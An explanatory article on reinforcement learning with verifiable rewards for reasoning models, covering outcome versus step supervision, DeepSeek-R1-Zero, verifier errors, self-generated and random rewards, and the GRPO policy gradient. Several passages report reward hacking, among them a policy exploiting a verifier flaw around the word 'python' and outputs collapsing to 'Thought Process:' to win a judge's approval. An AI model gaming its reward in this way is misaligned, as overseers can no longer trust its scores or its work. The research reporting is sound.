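# Outcome Supervision and Step Supervision in Reinforcement Learning on Reasoning Tasks

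## Background: kinds of supervision and how reasoning models are trained

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. The model writes out its working and then an answer, the program checks the answer, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. According to Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were the first models to use the method successfully, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

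People often describe this training as supervised at the outcome and unsupervised at the intermediate steps. "Supervised" and "unsupervised" each have more than one meaning in machine learning, so whether the description is true depends partly on which meanings are used.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. A step is one unit of that text, such as a line of calculation. A rollout is one complete attempt, including both the trace and the answer. The model being trained is also called the policy because, given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Drawing one token after another from these probabilities produces a rollout.

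The following problem serves as the example throughout. A ticket costs 4 pounds and covers one person one way. How much does a family of 3 pay to travel out and back? The answer is 24 pounds.

### What the learner receives from outside

The main kinds of machine learning come apart fairly well under a single question: what does the learner receive from outside for each example?

In supervised learning, the learner receives the correct output. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe the training set as pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output. In character recognition, x might be the 64 pixels of a small image and y the character it shows. The learner looks for a function that predicts y well on new inputs from the same source. For language models the usual form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which someone supplies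 a target text and training raises the probability of each token in it. An SFT example for the ticket problem might contain the question followed by "4×3=12, 12×2=24, the answer is 24", so the model is given the steps as well as the answer.

In self-supervised learning, the training procedure makes labels from raw data, for instance by hiding the next word of a web page and scoring the model's prediction of it. Language models get most of their early training this way. Unsupervised learning, in the strict sense, has no labels, and the learner looks for clusters or other structure in the data. But "unsupervised" can also mean only that no human wrote the labels. *A Survey on Self-supervised Pre-training for Sequential Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) uses this broader meaning, counting self-supervised learning as unsupervised, and notes that researchers long used "self-supervised"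 and "unsupervised" interchangeably. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, treat self-supervised learning as a third approach, separate from supervised and unsupervised learning.

In weak supervision, the learner receives labels that fall short of the full correct output. *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* divides it into incomplete supervision (only some examples have labels), inaccurate supervision (some labels are wrong) and inexact supervision (the labels are coarser than desired). Its example of inexact supervision is drug discovery, where a molecule can fold into many shapes and works as a drug if one of them is right. Chemists know which molecules work but not which shape is responsible, so they can label the molecule but not its shapes. An answer key that gives "24" without a worked solution is somewhat similar. One difference is that the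 molecule's shapes exist before training begins, whereas in RLVR the model writes the steps during training.

In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a score for something it did. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone and watching the signal bars. The bars show how strong the signal is where you are standing, but not where it is strongest or which direction to try next, so you have to move around to find out. Similarly, a learner that answers 14 on the ticket problem receives a 0 but isn't told that the correct answer is 24.

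Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the comparison on the same basis and gives reinforcement learning its own row beside supervised and unsupervised learning. But the categories overlap. Barto and Dietterich point out that any supervised task can become a reinforcement learning task if the loss is turned into a reward, so that a smaller error earns a larger reward, though they remark that it isn't clear why anyone would want to do this, since it makes the problem harder. There is no general way to convert a reinforcement learning task into a supervised one. An answer key can therefore be used in either kind of learning, and its presence alone doesn't show which kind is being used.

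A modern language model is usually trained with several kinds of supervision in turn. Lambert gives the order in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* as self-supervised learning on internet text, then supervised fine-tuning on instructions, then reinforcement learning.

### The RLVR loop

The change from SFT to RLVR shows most clearly in the training data. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) writes the SFT data as triples (q, r, a) of question, rationale and answer, and the RLVR data as pairs (q, a). With π for the policy, the two objectives are:

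- SFT: maximise the average of log π(r, a | q) over the triples (q, r, a).
- RLVR: maximise the average of R(q, a, y) over the pairs (q, a) and over rollouts y sampled from π(· | q).

The rationale r has dropped out of the second line. There is still a trace, inside y, but the policy wrote it.

Training then runs in a loop. In each iteration, the policy samples several rollouts for a question, such as the ticket problem. Because sampling is random, the rollouts differ, and on a question of moderate difficulty some will be right and some wrong.

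The verifier is the procedure that decides whether a final output is correct. For mathematics it can be a short pattern-matching rule. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the model puts its final answer in a box, and the rule extracts the boxed number and compares it with 77. For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests, which are inputs with known outputs. Lambert and his co-workers, who coined the name RLVR, had first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because a coding problem has many correct solutions, and tests can check one that nobody wrote down beforehand.

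The verdict is converted to a number, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some coding set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. A score that depends only on the final output is called an outcome reward. The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable, and the loop repeats, often on questions the model has already seen. According to Lambert, instruction tuning makes one or two passes over its data, while RLVR can make hundreds or thousands over the same few problems.

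Suppose the policy produces these four rollouts on the ticket problem.

| Trace | Steps | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4×3=12, 12×2=24 | 24 | 1 |
| B | "there are 3×2=6 people", 6×4=24 | 24 | 1 |
| C | 4×3=12 | 12 | 0 |
| D | 4+3=7, 7×2=14 | 14 | 0 |

Trace A is a sound solution. Trace B is a spurious trace because it reaches the right answer through a false statement, since there are 3 people making 6 journeys. It receives the same reward as A. Xiao and Zhu give a purer case, in which a model solves 2x + 4 = 10 correctly with nonsensical reasoning: it says that x is half of 10, which is 5, then subtracts 2 to get 3.

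The failed rollouts also vary in quality. Trace C has no arithmetic errors but leaves out the return journey. Trace D makes a much worse mistake, adding the price of a ticket to the number of people, and receives the same 0. The line "4×3=12" appears in both A and C, although A earned 1 and C earned 0. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem, and a single number per rollout leaves nearly all of it unsolved.

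### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best public example of the loop with little else mixed in is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pre-training, and went straight to reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a learner would benefit from seeing. (DeepSeek-R1 itself, the better-known model, went through further stages that did include fine-tuning.)

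Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 in total. Over the run's 10,400 updates, the model made about 5.3 million scored attempts. It received a fixed prompt with instructions to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, but no advice on how to reason. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

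DeepSeek's reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward used rules like those described above, matching the boxed answer for mathematics and using a compiler and test cases for code. The format reward went to rollouts that enclosed their reasoning in the proper tags. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as based solely on the correctness of final answers, which is slightly too strong because of the format reward. But the format reward does not depend on what the trace contains inside the tags. Lambert classes such rewards as serving usability rather than correctness. All four ticket traces, including trace D, would earn the format reward if they were in the right tags.

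DeepSeek did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks. A neural reward model is a second network trained to score rollouts. It can be an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether the final answer is correct, or a process reward model (PRM), which predicts whether each step is correct. DeepSeek had observed that these models are open to reward hacking in long training runs, meaning that the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have required more computing power and complicated the pipeline. For R1-Zero, the only reward for a rollout's content therefore came from a rule applied to its end.

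### Two premises, and three senses of "unsupervised"

The common description of RLVR breaks into two premises:

1. The final answer is supervised.
2. The steps are not.

Both premises are easy to find in current research. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies DeepSeek-R1's method as "outcome-supervised RL" and lists the outcome verifier as its supervision data, which is the first premise almost word for word. For the second, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states that the reward depends only on the final answer. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards carry no direct information about which steps were useful. *DASH* (2026) more cautiously describes "limited direct supervision for intermediate decisions". Because these last two claims cover only direct information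 and supervision, they leave open whether outcome rewards inform individual steps indirectly.

RLVR doesn't strictly need an answer key. *CPMobius* (2026) explains that one can sample many answers to a question, take the most common one as correct, and reward the rollouts that agree with it. No outside source supplies an answer, so it is hard to say in what sense the outcome is supervised. Authors also use the terms for supervision differently. Xiao and Zhu give supervised fine-tuning as an example of *outcome* supervision, although the fine-tuning on worked solutions that they describe a page earlier supplies every step.

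The second premise has a further ambiguity, because a step could be "unsupervised" in any of these senses:

- **Without labels.** Nobody has supplied a correct version of the step, or marked it right or wrong.
- **Without direct reward.** No part of the reward depends on the content of the step.
- **Without any training influence.** Training leaves the probability of writing the step as it was.

SFT on worked solutions provides labels for the steps but no reward. Steps can also be rewarded without human labels. Xiao and Zhu describe scoring a step by having the model finish the problem from there many times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. A PRM trained on those counts can then reward individual steps.

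The steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no labels during reinforcement learning, so they were unsupervised in the first sense. They were also unsupervised in the second sense, because the format reward checked only the tags. However, the model had already learned to predict the next word in worked steps during pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pre-training data included a significant amount of reasoning text, and that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

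One can check the first two senses by reading the data and the reward function, but the third, whether training influenced the steps, depends on how the model changed. DeepSeek writes that "we do not explicitly teach the model how to reason", and no label or reward targeted the changes seen in R1-Zero. Over the run, its traces grew steadily longer, and it began to re-examine its earlier steps and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" in such passages rose abruptly.

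## Whether checking the final answer is supervision

The first premise, that the final answer is supervised, seems true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, since its rewards came from an answer key and test cases that the model didn't write. But reinforcement learning theory distinguishes two ways of using a correct answer in training. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* calls the correct outputs of supervised learning instructive feedback and the scores of reinforcement learning evaluative feedback. Evaluative feedback depends on what the learner did, while instructive feedback is the same regardless.

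### A label the model never receives

Fine-tuning on the answer key to the ticket problem would raise the probability of writing "24" after the question, regardless of what the model would have answered by itself. In RLVR, the key stays inside the verifier, and the policy receives only a verdict computed from it.

The difference matters most on hard questions. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same question. If every rollout is wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that this is common even with a correct verifier. Fine-tuning on the answer key would still change the model on those questions.

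Sometimes the two kinds of feedback are nearly the same. On a yes-or-no question, a reward of 0 reveals the correct answer, as the key would. When a rollout earns a 1, the policy has produced the label itself, so making that rollout more probable also makes that label more probable. Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree, a method that drops the verdict and instead rewards the policy for the probability it gives to the key's answer after its own reasoning. With a single correct answer, this equals exact-match RLVR in expectation. This result is closely related to the likelihood view of outcome reward.

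RLVR with an answer key is "outcome-supervised" in the sense that someone outside the model supplied a label for each question. The term is misleading if it suggests that the model sees the answers.

### What comes from outside

Many RLVR set-ups have no answer key, and the outside contribution varies a good deal.

| Check | What comes from outside, besides the question | What the model produces |
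|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The correct answer | Trace and answer |
| Unit tests | Some inputs and their expected outputs | Trace and program |
| Proof checker | A formal statement of the theorem, and the rules of logic | Trace and formal proof |
| Majority vote | Nothing | Trace, answer and label |
| Model's own confidence | Nothing | Trace, answer and score |

Unit tests check what a program does on certain inputs, but not how it does it or what it does on other inputs, so they can pass incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. Answer-matching rules tend to make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers in unexpected forms. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically equivalent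 to the reference answer.

A little algebra shows how much of the signal survives such errors. Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong answers that a check accepts and ρ₋ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₊, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if the checker's errors are random, learning depends only on J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has J = 0.7, which should slow learning without changing its direction. Accepting answers by coin flip gives J = 0, and if J is below 0, the policy should get worse.

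Experiments partly support this. In one study in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), and Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.85%. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the formula predicts slow progress at worst.

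J also assumes that the policy can't influence the verifier's errors. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made a verifier wrongly reward answers that contained the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the literature that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it.

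### Labels the model makes for itself

With majority voting, the label comes from the model too. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without its answers. For each question, they sampled 64 responses from the policy, used the most common answer as the label, and trained on 32 of the responses. On the four ticket rollouts in the background section, the vote would pick 24, and the rewards would match those from the answer key. If two rollouts had forgotten the return journey and only one had reached 24, the vote would pick 12 and training would reinforce the mistake.

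The method worked surprisingly well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematical pre-training, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. An instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B improved from an average of 26.8% to 35.0% across four benchmarks. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct gained ten points on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

A model can improve by training on its own majority vote, partly because a wrong label still produces mostly right rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from the start of such training, when only 37% of the majority labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. If the vote wrongly picks 12, a rollout that gives another wrong answer, 14, still correctly gets a reward of 0. The labels can also improve as the policy does, and Zuo and colleagues found that trained models could exceed the majority-vote accuracy of the model they started from.

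Nothing in this loop can correct a model that usually makes the same mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between labels that might change if the model sampled again and errors that, in general, only external supervision can identify or correct. Longer training makes the problem worse. In one run in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. On large training sets, every self-generated reward in the survey eventually collapsed.

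A small amount of outside information makes a large difference here. When researchers accepted a majority answer only if it came with a proof that the checker Lean could verify, one model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with the true answers. In another study, labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

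Outside labels can also play a part in methods presented as working without them. In *CPMöbius*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have one model, the Coach, invent problems for another, the Player, which trains on majority votes. They call this stage data-free. But the Coach's reward depends on how much the Player's accuracy improves on a fixed evaluation set, which requires answers supplied from outside.

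Confidence rewards don't even need answers that can be compared. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) compute how large a gradient each rollout would produce if the model were trained to reproduce it. They reward the rollouts with the smallest gradients, after correcting for length, on the idea that these fit the current policy best. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on 7,500 problems without answers raised its average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 42.58% to 69.77%, compared with 67.14% for training with the answer key.

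That result needs some caution, partly because Wen and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the untrained 7B model scored 43.06%, while the untrained 3B model scored 67.93%. The larger model probably scored so much lower because it had trouble presenting its answers, and training may have fixed that as much as it improved the model's mathematics.

### Rewards with no information in them

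If a model can improve without outside labels, it's natural to ask whether the reward needs to contain anything at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%:

| Reward of 1 for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority answer | 27.1 |
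| Matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin flip has J = 0, so by the formula above the policy should have learned nothing from it. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models behaved more as expected, improving little or getting worse under the spurious rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python, although it had no way to run any, and those responses were right much more often than the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share to 95.6%. Forcing responses to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the improvement without any training, raising accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 8.2%.

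Shao and colleagues derive that random rewards can reinforce what a model already tends to do because GRPO clips its updates, limiting how far training can move a token's probability in one go. Without clipping, random rewards should raise each response's probability as often as they lower it, so the effects should cancel. When the researchers removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping its main explanation and acknowledges that gains from random rewards need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

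Others attribute the gains to leaked test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, it completed none. They then generated new arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found small gains on LiveMathBench, but they came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model was learning the answer format.

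Leakage can't be the whole story, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran both kinds of reward on saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. The effect depended heavily on the point they started from:

| Starting point | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
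| Early pre-training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly into mid-training | Large | 26.8 points |

Mid-training is a later stage of training on selected, more task-focused text. The 26.8-point gain from random rewards is an average over eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect also did not last across the twelve mid-training copies, where the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points in only three.

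In the same study, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step. Some runs still improved, the best from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. They also prove that a reward drawn independently of the response carries no information about which responses are correct, so the model's gains did not come from the check.

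Researchers still dispute why training on random rewards can improve a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens. It says the gains occur because stronger models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues respond with an experiment that trained two copies of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. The later copy gained more.

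Better scores after RLVR are poor evidence that checking the final answer supervised the model. They need to be compared with scores from a random-reward run, preferably on questions the model can't have seen. This comparison strongly supports the first premise for the checkpoint from the end of OLMo-2's pre-training, where correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points and random rewards raised it by only 4.3.

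### How weak the check can be

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) is the most systematic study of how much supervision RLVR needs. Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so that every problem initially offered both successes and failures to learn from. They then weakened the supervision in three ways.

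Trained on eight problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 over about 300 updates, by which time its training reward had levelled off. A run with 2,048 problems was no better after the same number of updates. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct levelled off after 55 updates with a gain of 10.8 points, and Llama models needed at least 512 problems to learn much that transferred.

**Wrong labels.** Here they replaced some of the answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models tolerated 30% wrong labels. Qwen models on mathematics and science kept improving even at 70%, while Llama on those subjects and Qwen on graph puzzles got worse at 50% and above. Llama's training reward in mathematics hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, so it was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones. However, another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey used the same kind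 of labels and found that accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points at 100%.

Without labels, majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models, and a confidence reward led to collapse in every setting. Late in one run that collapsed under majority voting, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so they all earned full reward.

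Rahman and colleagues found that the successful models' traces supported their answers better, as judged by another language model. Diversity didn't explain the success, since Llama's responses were more diverse than Qwen's. In mathematics, Llama often reached a correct answer through a trace that didn't justify it, which the researchers interpreted as memorisation.

To test this, they took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, continued its pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. This model learned in all three weak settings. When they removed the reasoning from the fine-tuning data, the model mostly failed to learn, even with the extra pre-training. The models are small, and the judgements of the traces come from only eight problems at a time. Still, the experiment suggests that weak outcome supervision can be enough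 when a model has already had good supervision of its steps.

### Proofs, where the output contains the steps

The outputs so far have been short, such as a boxed number or a program. A theorem has no short answer to compare, so the proof itself has to be checked. In a formal system such as Lean, the model writes its proof in a precise language and the checker verifies every inference. One false line, like the one about six people in trace B, makes the checker reject the whole proof. The reward is still an outcome reward, but it depends on every step of the output.

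Checking a proof in Lean doesn't amount to giving the model feedback on each step. If the reward is only whether Lean accepts the proof, a proof with forty sound lines and one gap gets the same 0 as gibberish, so the credit assignment problem remains. The model may also write informal reasoning before the formal proof. Lean doesn't check this reasoning, so it can be full of errors as long as the proof that follows is sound.

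As Gupta and Joshi explain, Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't certify that the statement captures the problem its author had in mind. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuous, and others were impossible to prove. The formal statement is therefore the crucial outside input, much like the number in an answer key.

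DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, does something similar for proofs in ordinary language. Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for broadly sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. DeepSeek then trained a verifier model to list a proof's faults and predict the score. A verifier can predict a low score correctly while inventing the faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check that the faults were real. The verifier's score became the main part of the reward for the model that writes the proofs. DeepSeek used no reference proofs, and in the later rounds it also replaced the human scores with labels from repeated runs of its own verifiers.

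A grader that reads the argument can catch errors that an answer key can't, but it is also easier to fool than Lean. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as judge in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs came to contain only the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve them.

DeepSeekMath-V2's grader scores the proof that the model submits but not the thinking before it, as in the formal case. A line of mathematics is therefore part of the outcome if it is in the submitted proof, and a step if it appears only in the thinking. Gupta and Joshi face the same choice about what to grade when they define a verifier's errors. Accepting a correct answer from flawed reasoning is a false positive if the reward is meant for valid reasoning, but not an error if it is meant for correct answers.

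The ticket problem shows that the boundary between outcome and steps depends on how the task is defined. Trace B succeeds if the task is to give a number, but the same text fails if the task is to hand in the working for marking. For R1-Zero's mathematics, DeepSeek treated the boxed answer as the outcome, so everything before the box counted as steps.

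## How a reward on the answer changes the steps

Even when a verifier checks only the boxed number, training changes the steps before it, because the update acts on the probability of the whole rollout, and most of a rollout consists of those steps.

### The policy gradient

For a question q, the expected reward J is the probability of each possible rollout y times its reward, added up over all rollouts:

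J = Σ π(y | q) · R(y)

Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that J rises fastest. The verifier's rule doesn't depend on the parameters, so only π changes. The derivative of log x is 1/x, which means that ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and therefore

∇J = Σ π(y | q) · R(y) · ∇log π(y | q)

This is an average over rollouts, so sampling some rollouts gives an estimate of it. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

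∇J = average over rollouts of R(y) · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more probable at its position. The reward multiplies every term, whether the token is in the answer or in the first line of working. (*Part 3* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial gives the derivation in more detail.) The formula rules out the third sense of "unsupervised" from the background section, in which training leaves a step's probability unchanged.

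If every R(y) were 1 and people had written the texts, the formula would be the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, uses this to put supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one framework. The two methods differ in where the text comes from and in the number that multiplies its gradient.

With rewards of 0 and 1, only successes contribute to the gradient, since a failure multiplies its term by zero. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, so that failures count as negative. A baseline that doesn't depend on the rollout leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities add up to 1, which makes ∇log π average to zero. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues note in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000) that the choice of baseline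 can still greatly affect how noisy the gradient estimate is.

Earlier algorithms trained a second network to predict the reward and used its prediction as the baseline. GRPO uses the average reward of the group of rollouts for the same question. In its outcome version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Shao and colleagues call this version "outcome supervision". They also tried GRPO with a reward on each step.

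### One update on the four traces

The four ticket traces earned 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation would get ±0.87.)

| Trace | First step | Second step | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4×3=12 | 12×2=24 | +1 |
| B | "there are 3×2=6 people" | 6×4=24 | +1 |
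| C | 4×3=12 | none | −1 |
| D | 4+3=7 | 7×2=14 | −1 |

The false claim in B gets the same positive advantage as the correct first step in A. A raises the probability of "4×3=12" and C lowers it. The two rollouts are identical up to that point, so these changes cancel exactly if every token has equal weight. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to write that there are 6 people, without making it more likely to begin with the correct calculation.

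The original version of GRPO does slightly worse here because it divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Trace C is about half as long as trace A, so each of its tokens counts for about twice as much, and the net effect is to push down the probability of "4×3=12".

*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) criticises GRPO for treating all correct answers alike and all incorrect ones alike.

### Why the average push can still be right

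The policy gradient is an average over many rollouts, and four are too few to show what it does to a step. On average, one can replace the final reward by the expected reward of all the rollouts that might continue from the step in question, as OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves. With rewards of 0 and 1, that expected reward is the pass rate from that point on. The pass rate just before the step is a permissible baseline, since it depends only on the text already written. Subtracting it gives

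advantage of a step = pass rate after the step − pass rate before it

On average, an update based on the final answer's reward makes a step more likely if the step raises the chance of success and less likely if it lowers that chance. This happens without anyone labelling steps or calculating pass rates.

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible continuation and converts the scores into probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, when each score can change independently, the average policy-gradient update to a continuation's score is proportional to the product of how often the policy reaches that point, the probability that it picks the continuation, and the continuation's advantage.

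Suppose the policy always opens the ticket problem in one of three ways, with the invented probabilities and pass rates below. In this example, rollouts that begin with 6 people often fail because many of them double the cost again for the return journey and answer 48. The pass rate before the first step is 0.5×0.8 + 0.2×0.3 + 0.3×0 = 0.46.

| Opening | Probability | Pass rate after it | Advantage | Average push | Net push from the four traces |
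|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×3=12 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.34 | +0.170 | 0 |
| "there are 3×2=6 people" | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.032 | +1 |
| 4+3=7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.138 | −1 |

The last column adds up GRPO advantages, so only its signs can be compared with those in the column before. Trace B was a lucky draw. With more rollouts, the false claim would go down and the correct calculation would go up.

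The same arithmetic shows which step of trace C is at fault. After "4×3=12" the pass rate is 0.8, so stopping there lowers it by 0.8, while going on to 24 raises it by 0.2. An outcome reward can't make this distinction within a single rollout. Before dividing by the standard deviation, it weights the first step of C by 0 − 0.46 = −0.46 and the same step in A by 1 − 0.46 = +0.54. But 80% of the rollouts with this opening succeed and 20% fail, so the step's average weight is 0.8×0.54 − 0.2×0.46 = +0.34, which is exactly its advantage. Each rollout therefore gives a very noisy measurement of each step's advantage, and the noise averages out over many rollouts.

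GRPO only approximates this average. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, dividing by length gives some rollouts more weight than others, and clipping limits some changes to the policy.

Even the exact average measures how useful a step is, rather than whether it is true. If 90% of the rollouts that began with the false claim of 6 people reached 24, that claim would have an advantage of +0.32, compared with +0.22 for the correct opening. A step's advantage also depends on what the policy tends to do next. Suppose the policy usually left out the return journey, so that the pass rate after "4×3=12" was only 0.2, while the false claim still led to 24 in 90% of cases. The correct opening would then have an advantage of −0.08, and training would make it less likely.

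Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers should favour correct reasoning anyway. Let p be the share of traces that are correct throughout, α the probability that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for an incorrect trace. They prove that in large groups the average GRPO advantages approach

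- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct traces
- −p(α − β)/σ for incorrect traces

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to about +1.00 and −0.43. Correct traces gain as long as α is greater than β and the group contains both successes and failures.

The condition that α exceeds β is plausible, because a complete and correct trace should nearly always end in the right answer. It is less plausible that β will fall during training and widen the gap, as Wen and colleagues expect. The theorem doesn't establish this, and the update tends to raise β, because incorrect traces that happen to reach the right answer get a positive advantage while other incorrect traces get a negative one.

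One experiment suggests that β can rise a great deal. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), training on answers raised a 7B Qwen model's accuracy on hard logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%. As the theorem predicts, the share of reasoning that a GPT model judged sound also rose, but only from 9.0% to 21.97%. These figures imply that β, the share of unsound traces that reach the right answer, rose from just over 40% to nearly 90%.

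### When the signal is too weak

Averaging over rollouts removes noise slowly. Suppose a step raises the pass rate from 50% to 52%. Distinguishing that effect from chance at two standard errors would take about 5,000 rollouts with the step and 5,000 without it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 16 rollouts per question at a time. Training can pick up such small effects only if the errors cancel over many updates and the same kind of step appears in many questions, so that what the model learns on one carries over to others.

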